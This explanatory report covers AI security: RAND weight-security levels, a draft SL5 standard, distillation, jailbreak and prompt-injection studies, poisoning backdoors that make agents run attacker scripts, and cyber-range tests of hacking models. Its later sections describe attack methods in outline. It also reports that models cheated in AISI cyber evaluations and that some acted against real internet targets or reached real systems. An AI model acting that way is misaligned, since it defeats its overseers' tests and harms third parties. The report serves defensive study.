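At RAND's security level 2 (SL2), a company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy on its network and logs all sensitive activity. Most professional hackers would struggle to get past these measures, but a researcher at the company is already inside. RAND notes that the SL2 threat model excludes insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

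SL3 is the first level designed to protect against the company's own researchers. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. People and automated systems look for unusual behaviour, a dedicated programme deals with insider threats, and outside testers simulate what a disloyal employee would do. The company also reduces the number of people with access, which leaves fewer who could be bribed.

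At SL4 an intelligence agency funds the attack and can give the researcher tools that exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. RAND therefore recommends protecting the critical points with hardware instead of relying on software. One measure, confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them. Another is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

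A bandwidth limit would greatly slow the theft of model weights while leaving room for normal use. A two-terabyte model could be copied out in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but it would take about six months at one megabit a second. The slower channel could still carry roughly 20,000 words of the model's answers every second. The experts disagreed sharply about the idea. Some called it incredibly useful and said it would cause little inconvenience, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

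At RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5), the weights are on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody enters the facility unsupervised, guards routinely inspect devices, and lost encryption keys cannot be recovered, because any recovery system would give attackers another way in. The company also protects the people who handle sensitive material, since a state that fails to bribe them may threaten them. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

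*Securing AI Model Weights* defines an SL5 system cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. It said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the experts consulted thought that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view is hard to believe, given that states have broken into American intelligence agencies and nuclear plants. Still, the disagreement makes the protection provided by SL4 and SL5 much less certain than that provided by SL2.

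### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings and chips

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as a first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed as individuals, so their companies are not committed to the contents.

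The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a frontier developer could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask companies to operate at SL5 today. In six months a company can change its password rules or restrict its software, but it cannot put up a shielded building, obtain a new kind of chip or vet several hundred employees. The first draft therefore covers the measures that take years and leaves most of the others for later versions, including many that companies with strong security already use. It is written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so that a company already following the catalogue can see what is new.

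One of the main intended users of the SL5 network that Thiergart and colleagues propose is a developer close to fully automating its AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A model that can do such research would be worth more to its developer inside the company than as a product, and an enemy would have strong reasons to steal it or sabotage the work. According to RAND, no company could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products. The SL5 network avoids this obstacle by having no outside connection, which is possible because the developer uses the model internally.

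The design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. The enclaves sit within a larger isolated network, possibly spread over several sites, where AI systems can write and run experiments in confined environments. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails.

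All of this equipment must be in rooms that follow the US intelligence community's rules for handling its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, normally without windows. Shielding keeps radio emissions in, and separate power conditioning stops a spy from reading the machines' activity off the power line. Every device is wired, people enter through double interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Designing these features into a building is far cheaper than adding them to a finished data centre. The company must also decide early whether it is guarding only against theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage, because different rules apply.

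Securing the chips is difficult because AI developers rely on other companies to make them. The standard calls for processors that decrypt the weights only internally and block access from the host computer, even if an attacker controls that computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected part of the main processor for some of this, and makers of commercial chips do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so an AI developer that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

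Private companies cannot investigate their staff the way governments do before granting security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether the strictest private vetting is good enough. Large data transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The researchers suggest daily courier deliveries to keep the sites in step, but call the idea speculative. This version also has no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, although they expect the defences against states to cover much of that threat.

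The main objection to the approach is that companies must pay for the buildings and chips before they know whether they will need them. But waiting is also risky, because a company that starts in 2028 cannot be ready that year, however much it spends.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below SL3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) takes this to mean that the companies can withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states such as China. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the rating comes from security assessments that two unnamed people described to the Financial Times.

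Being "slightly below" SL3 matters more than it sounds, because SL3 is the first level on RAND's scale that covers insiders. A company just short of it may be well defended against hackers but still vulnerable to a bribed researcher. However, there is no official minimum. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the companies as below the "required" Level 3, but RAND presents its levels as a guide, says they are not a standard, and leaves others to decide how much security a given model needs.

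The rating is plausible and would mean that the companies have improved. RAND (2024) listed seven urgent measures in its May press release, most of them from SL3, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems and running insider threat programmes. It said that none was in wide use but all were feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, two of the leading developers seem to have adopted most of these measures, but the capabilities a thief would want have grown much faster.

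Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reported. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has also backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems, partly to judge how well their safeguards work. Without such access, outsiders have to rely on leaks like this one.

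Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses weight security mainly as a barrier against Anthropic's own models. It lists weight security with sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) and code review as ways to block a model that misbehaves inside the company. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic says its models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe". A blog post about the report's cybersecurity content (rud.is, 2026) links changes throughout the document, including its appendix on weight security, to a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

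In that test the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured. No weights left the company, but the incidents illustrate misconfiguration, one of RAND's 38 methods, and show why RAND wants hardware-enforced isolation from SL4 upwards.

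Encryption, which every level depends on, also became a concern in the same week. The US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a significant threat to it, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. One fear is that spies are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Model weights are less exposed to this than diplomatic cables, because a model recorded today will probably be out of date by the time anyone can decrypt it. But if attackers could soon break the encryption, the links between a developer's data centres would be an obvious target.

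### Secrets that do not fit in one file

A rival who can't steal a model may try to learn how to train one instead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these research secrets, meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. Weights are one very large file that few employees need to read in full, while know-how is scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the memories of staff. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal it, and bandwidth limits don't stop someone from remembering it.

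Adapting its earlier method, RAND found 44 ways to steal know-how, again in nine categories, and proposed five "insight security levels" matched to the same five classes of attacker. RAND is fairly optimistic about the lower levels, which largely match good industry practice that most frontier developers may already follow.

Protecting know-how gets harder at higher security levels because the protection interferes with research. Researchers make progress by telling one another what worked, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. A state that steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, so the theft does less immediate harm than the theft of a finished model. But the method can improve every model the state trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model, which soon goes out of date. The method may well be more valuable than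 the weights to a country with plenty of computing power.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company can lose much of a model's value even if nobody steals its weights. In distillation, a rival sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival's model picks up some of the original's abilities, and the rival skips part of the research and data collection that the original needed. Distillation does not require a security breach, because the rival only uses answers that the model is meant to give. Even storing the weights in an SL5 enclave does not prevent it if the company sells access to the model.

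In 2024 RAND included distillation among its 38 methods of stealing model weights and gave it low scores, estimating a 20–40% chance of success for crime syndicates and leading state agencies and 40–60% for the strongest states. It noted that these estimates could change very rapidly.

In 2026 Anthropic accused actors linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of running the largest illicit distillation campaign against Claude so far to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. Qubit, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million interactions between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic also said that two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, passed some of their users' conversations to Claude models without telling the users.

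The accusations come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, only one of its cases, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's most capable models, those of the Fable or Mythos class. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* quotes Anthropic's description of that case as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign". The evidence for who was behind the traffic is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, although it is also the only party that can see the logs.

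The usual defence, a limit on how many questions anyone can ask with the same credentials, is weak against a campaign of 151 million questions. RAND recommends such a limit from SL3 upwards. Spread over three months, the campaign comes to about 1.6 million questions a day. If each account asked 1,000 questions a day, which a busy software company might do legitimately, the operators would need only about 1,600 accounts. A developer has to spot that the accounts belong together, and the operators can vary the payment details, locations and subject matter. Developers can also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which would be valuable training material, but Panfilov and colleagues showed that customers could recover it.

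Distillation still gives a rival less than stealing the weights would. The copy is only as good as the rival's own training and computing power allow, and it is unlikely to match the original in everything. But distillation poses a similar safety problem to theft, because the rival decides which of the original model's refusals the copy keeps, and the original developer has no say in how anyone uses it.

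### What tighter security costs

Each step up RAND's scale costs more than the one before, and from SL4 up, security also makes work slower and less convenient. RAND says that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Some experts insisted that a company cannot secure its model weights unless it limits access to people numbering in the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable, since many researchers need to run, adjust and study the model every day. RAND's compromise is to give more people access through narrow interfaces that let them use the weights but not copy them.

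The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would change a researcher's daily work much more. It prohibits interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so a researcher could not type a command, look at the result and try another. All code would have to be tested and signed before it ran there. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter the secure rooms unescorted, and they would have to accept interviews, intensive monitoring of their work on sensitive systems and restrictions on what they do after they leave. New data from outside would stay in a separate area until the company had screened it for hidden attacks, with a person reviewing whatever the automatic screening flagged.

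Some of this burden would fall on alignment research. Interpretability researchers need direct access to a model's weights, and Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability among the tasks that must be done inside the enclaves. Outside researchers, who find some of the faults that developers miss, would have even more trouble getting access. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the burden by allowing faster, less restricted experiments on the wider isolated network, but experiments that must read the weights directly cannot move there.

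Supply chains would also have to change, because at SL5 RAND wants hardware and software to come only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. Few AI developers design their own chips, and fewer still write all the software that runs on them. Thiergart and colleagues ask for lists of approved manufacturers, inspections for counterfeit or altered parts, several suppliers where possible, and contracts that hold subcontractors to the same duties. A developer racing to fill a data centre would have fewer sellers to choose from and wait longer for delivery.

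A company that accepts all this before its rivals do loses research time in a market where a few months' lead is valuable, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the world, which is safer if a hostile state does not get the model. Commercial self-interest will therefore tend to produce too little security, especially against states, which is a strong argument for laws that bind every developer equally. The experts who spoke to the Financial Times instead emphasised closer work with the US government, which has specialist skills and classified intelligence about what foreign attackers can do. In return, developers would have to let the government further into their operations. When RAND analyses attacks by states, it mostly assumes the state is foreign, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use the state's power against targets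 at home.

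## Defending models against hostile inputs and poisoned training data

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, an attacker can still manipulate the model, because a useful model has to take in text from outside. Customers type requests into it, agents built on it read email and web pages, and the developer trains it on documents from the public internet. Each route allows a different kind of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get the model to break its rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended under attack.

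### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

Researchers usually report robustness as an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. An attacker who fails can normally try again, so even a low rate can still leave a model vulnerable. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 500 attempts, that chance is over 99%.

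Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers improve their odds by learning from their failures, and some requests may be so well defended that no number of attempts will succeed.

Published attack success rates also differ in what they count. Some give the share of single attempts that succeed. Others give the share of test scenarios in which at least one of 15, 32 or 150 attempts succeeds, which is usually much higher. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, for example, gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Opus 5, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. If each further set of 15 attempts had the same chance of success, the rate after 150 would be about 18%.

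### Jailbreaks

A user might try to get a forbidden request past the model by presenting it as fiction, claiming an authority they don't have or disguising the wording. If the trick works, the model produces the recipe or attack code that its developer trained it to withhold.

The first defence is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers also add classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers, and some monitor the model's reasoning too. An attacker then has to get past several systems. Limits on the model's actions help less here, because the answer itself is often harmful.

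The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures these defences by how long its experts need to break them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaking was getting harder. Testers needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to get help with biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours and a new technique to get it from another released six months later.

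Progress was uneven. UK AISI's *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The testers found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and they attributed the improvement mainly to how much effort a company had put into its safeguards.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool therefore probably needs less than seven hours of expert work.

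In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research nonprofit FAR.AI put a dollar price on jailbreaks. They broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance on four leading models. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas covering mass-casualty weapons and hacking.

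Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. With expert guidance, the numbers rose to 385 out of 500 for Grok and 231 out of 500 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

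The two zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. As a rule of thumb, no successes in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which they say include the institute's February method. The gap between developers is better established, and it matters because a terrorist refused by one model can try another.

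An earlier test by Cisco found Grok and Gemini much more vulnerable to attack than Claude and GPT. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how the company tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with attacks spread over a conversation. Spreading attacks over a conversation raised the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%, against GPT-5.4 from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and against the Claude models from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. The rate against one version of Grok reached 88%. Cisco sells security products, but FAR.AI's test produced a similar ranking.

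Cisco found that switching on the same Grok model's reasoning mode cut the success rate roughly in half. A safety score for one configuration may therefore mislead a buyer who is running the other.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection harms the user through text that a third party has placed where an agent will read it, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. The model receives the user's instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, and it treats a planted sentence as an instruction. The result is usually a harmful action, such as sending private data to a stranger, deleting a file or inserting a flaw into a program.

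*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which attackers also had to hide what they had done. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message in the inbox tells the agent to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

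The contest drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 of them for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

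Unlike a real attacker, the contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Few real incidents are known. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a software security foundation, has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language models for the third year.

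### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences have failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero, but those tests had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose automated ones. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding success) and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

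The failures covered several kinds of defence:

- Two defences rely on prompting, either by marking which text the model should trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- Meta SecAlign trains the model to ignore injected instructions. Its rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Separate detectors screen text for attacks. Three of the four let through more than 90%, and the fourth 71%.
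- MELON runs the model a second time on a different task to see whether it still takes the same suspicious actions. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% once they knew.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The attackers had large computing budgets, so these rates don't show how often a casual criminal would succeed, and Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as an inexpensive way to stop unsophisticated attacks. The study does weaken the case for testing defences on old attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, adds that even an adaptive test can make a defence look stronger than it is if it leaves out whole types of attack.

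By autumn 2026, human contests were no longer finding many successful attacks. Fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's contest worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They set 16 AI agents, in eight teams, to work on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes, saw one another's best results, and together had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target model resisted every attempt.

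| Target model | 150 attempts, weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 150 attempts, stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) | 320 attempts, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A developer that tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have recorded a perfect score. The decline from 87% after 150 attempts to 66% after 320 is a little steeper than repetition alone would produce, since a constant rate of decline would have left about 74%. The agents may have been learning as they went, but with 100 scenarios the difference could be chance.

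Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to products. First, the planted instructions were for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model that follows those may well refuse plainly harmful ones. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine harmless steps to produce a harmful result. Second, they switched off every defence outside the Gemini models.

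Those outer defences seem to matter a great deal. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time when the model relied only on its training. When Anthropic added a scanner for hidden instructions in incoming text and a layer that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic was testing its own product, and zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

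*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that only a check outside the model held up. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that inspected each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are an easy case because the programmer can specify in advance what to look for. A rule that recognises bad advice would be much harder to write.

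The most dependable way to protect agents is to limit what they can do. Coker relays OWASP's advice to assume attackers will get past the model and to restrict its tools and permissions accordingly. An assistant that can read email but cannot send or delete it without its owner's approval will do little damage even if an attacker takes it over with a planted message. These limits make the agent less convenient, because each approval request takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

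### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison training data by putting documents where a developer is likely to collect them, usually on the public web. The documents link a trigger, a particular piece of text, to the behaviour the attacker wants, and the model learns that link during training. The trained model then has a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until the trigger appears and then does what the attacker planned. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

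Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave larger models more text, as developers do in practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data, intending to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase.

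The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, whatever the size of the model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training data. The researchers also poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the trigger made the model answer them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

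Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a far more harmful behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script that the attacker could rewrite at any time.

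When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 runs on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger. (If every prompt were equally susceptible, a chance of about 8% per run would produce that figure.) The rates for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in the victim's own request. The largest model's rate was 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant in front of the agent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

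Complicated behaviour seems to need far more poison than gibberish does, so these results do not mean that 250 documents can take over an agent. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' poison amounted to about half a million documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 and the rare string as the trigger, the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts. An attacker may still be able to plant half a million documents, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of a typical training set. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own because success rose with model size, but frontier models are orders of magnitude larger and the team lacked the resources to test them.

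Developers can prefer trusted sources and screen the training data, but a filter would have to catch nearly everything, and the most effective poison in the experiment read like ordinary technical writing. They can also monitor and limit what the finished agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before any harm happens, so a developer can run it in a sealed environment, restrict it to approved commands or ask a person to confirm the risky ones. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in some of the 2025 experiments, but the agents' backdoors survived an entire clean training process, so it is not a reliable defense.

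### Why alignment and security researchers both claim this work

As with Claude Opus 4, alignment researchers train the refusals and security researchers look for ways around them. The two fields' terms also overlap. Kurakin and colleagues describe jailbreaks as going around a model's "alignment safeguards", and UK AISI lists refusal training among the safeguards its testers attack.

Developers then use the testers' results for more training. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection. They note the same pattern in image recognition, where only training against freshly generated attacks made models meaningfully robust. An alignment team therefore needs to work with a capable attacker, human or automated, if it wants its model's refusals to last.

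Prompt injection also raises the basic alignment question of whose wishes a model should follow. The DeepMind experiment used harmless goals because a model that resists a harmful instruction may only have recognised the harm. When a model ignores a harmless instruction from a web page, it has correctly given priority to its user.

Poisoning matters to alignment researchers because they worry about models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Planting a backdoor gives them such a model, and because they know what is hidden, they can check whether a method finds it. Hu and colleagues included standard examples of safe behaviour in their clean training, but these did not remove the backdoor.

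The two groups tend to differ over how to handle the remaining failures. Better training lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds, which may be enough for a chatbot facing occasional mischief. Security engineers assume that some attempt will succeed and plan for what happens next. The permission limits they set work even when no one knows where a bad instruction came from. For example, an agent that needs approval to delete files cannot delete them without it, whether the attempt results from a hostile web page, poisoned training data or the agent's own initiative.

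## AI systems as attackers, defenders and insiders

Limits on what an agent may do protect the people who run it, but not anyone else if the person running the agent wants it to break into other people's computers. The best models can now do much of that work alone, so security researchers measure how good each new model is at hacking. Software companies are using the same models to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers exploit them.

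### How researchers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests of a model's hacking ability are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which it has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles set by the UK's AI Security Institute. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But each puzzle tests a single skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines.

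Researchers test whole intrusions in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses. The model gets a starting point and a goal, such as taking over the network, and an attempt succeeds only if the model reaches the goal. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Partial progress matters because a human attacker could take over where the model got stuck.

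Scores on cyber evaluations depend heavily on how testers run them. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move, so a failure may only mean that the tester stopped too soon. It also found cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success can also mislead unless someone reads the record of what the model did.

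A third measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in expert working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

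Simulated networks contain only what their builders thought to include, so some evaluators use real software. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports results on challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 39% of the hard ones and Sol 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

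### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the institute's hardest range. Zero Energy is much better protected than The Last Ones, which was a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in, and its builders planted no such route.

The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), it has separate corporate, management and research domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software on each computer that looks for malicious activity. The institute built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The model had to gain administrator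 control of the research domain, which it proved by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. It had a network connection but no login, and the testers told it only the goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the UK's hardest cybersecurity test. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, although The Decoder says it nearly completes The Last Ones. The institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test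 in five hours*.

Twelve successes in 12 runs could come from a model whose true success rate is as low as about 78%, but that rate would be almost as useful to an attacker. The cost may matter more. RAND assumes that its weakest class of attacker, a lone amateur, can spend $1,000 on an operation, enough for five typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical run used 73 million tokens, 29 times the limit set for the institute's February estimate of time horizons, so a test with that limit would have ended long before the model succeeded.

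The conditions of the test differed from those of a real attack, mostly in the model's favour.

| Condition in the test | What a real attacker would face |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Refusals and account monitoring, unless the attacker has a model without them |
| Nobody watched the network or responded to the intrusion | Possibly a security team that notices and cuts off access |
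| A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | The extra job of getting inside first |
| A Windows feature that shields stored credentials was off | The feature may be on |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Usually cloud services, but also old equipment and staff who make mistakes |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Freedom to look things up, use other tools and steer the model |

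The setup error greatly affects what the result shows. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's description of the models' starting position as "assumed compromise". The result is better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of its ability to break in. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

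The effect of having no defenders is harder to assess. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would have given a security team 15 hours to notice something. But many organisations have nobody watching at night, and the automatic protection on each computer did not stop the models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

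The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' skill, since more money or human help would probably improve the results, but a less fair forecast of what criminals will achieve with the public versions.

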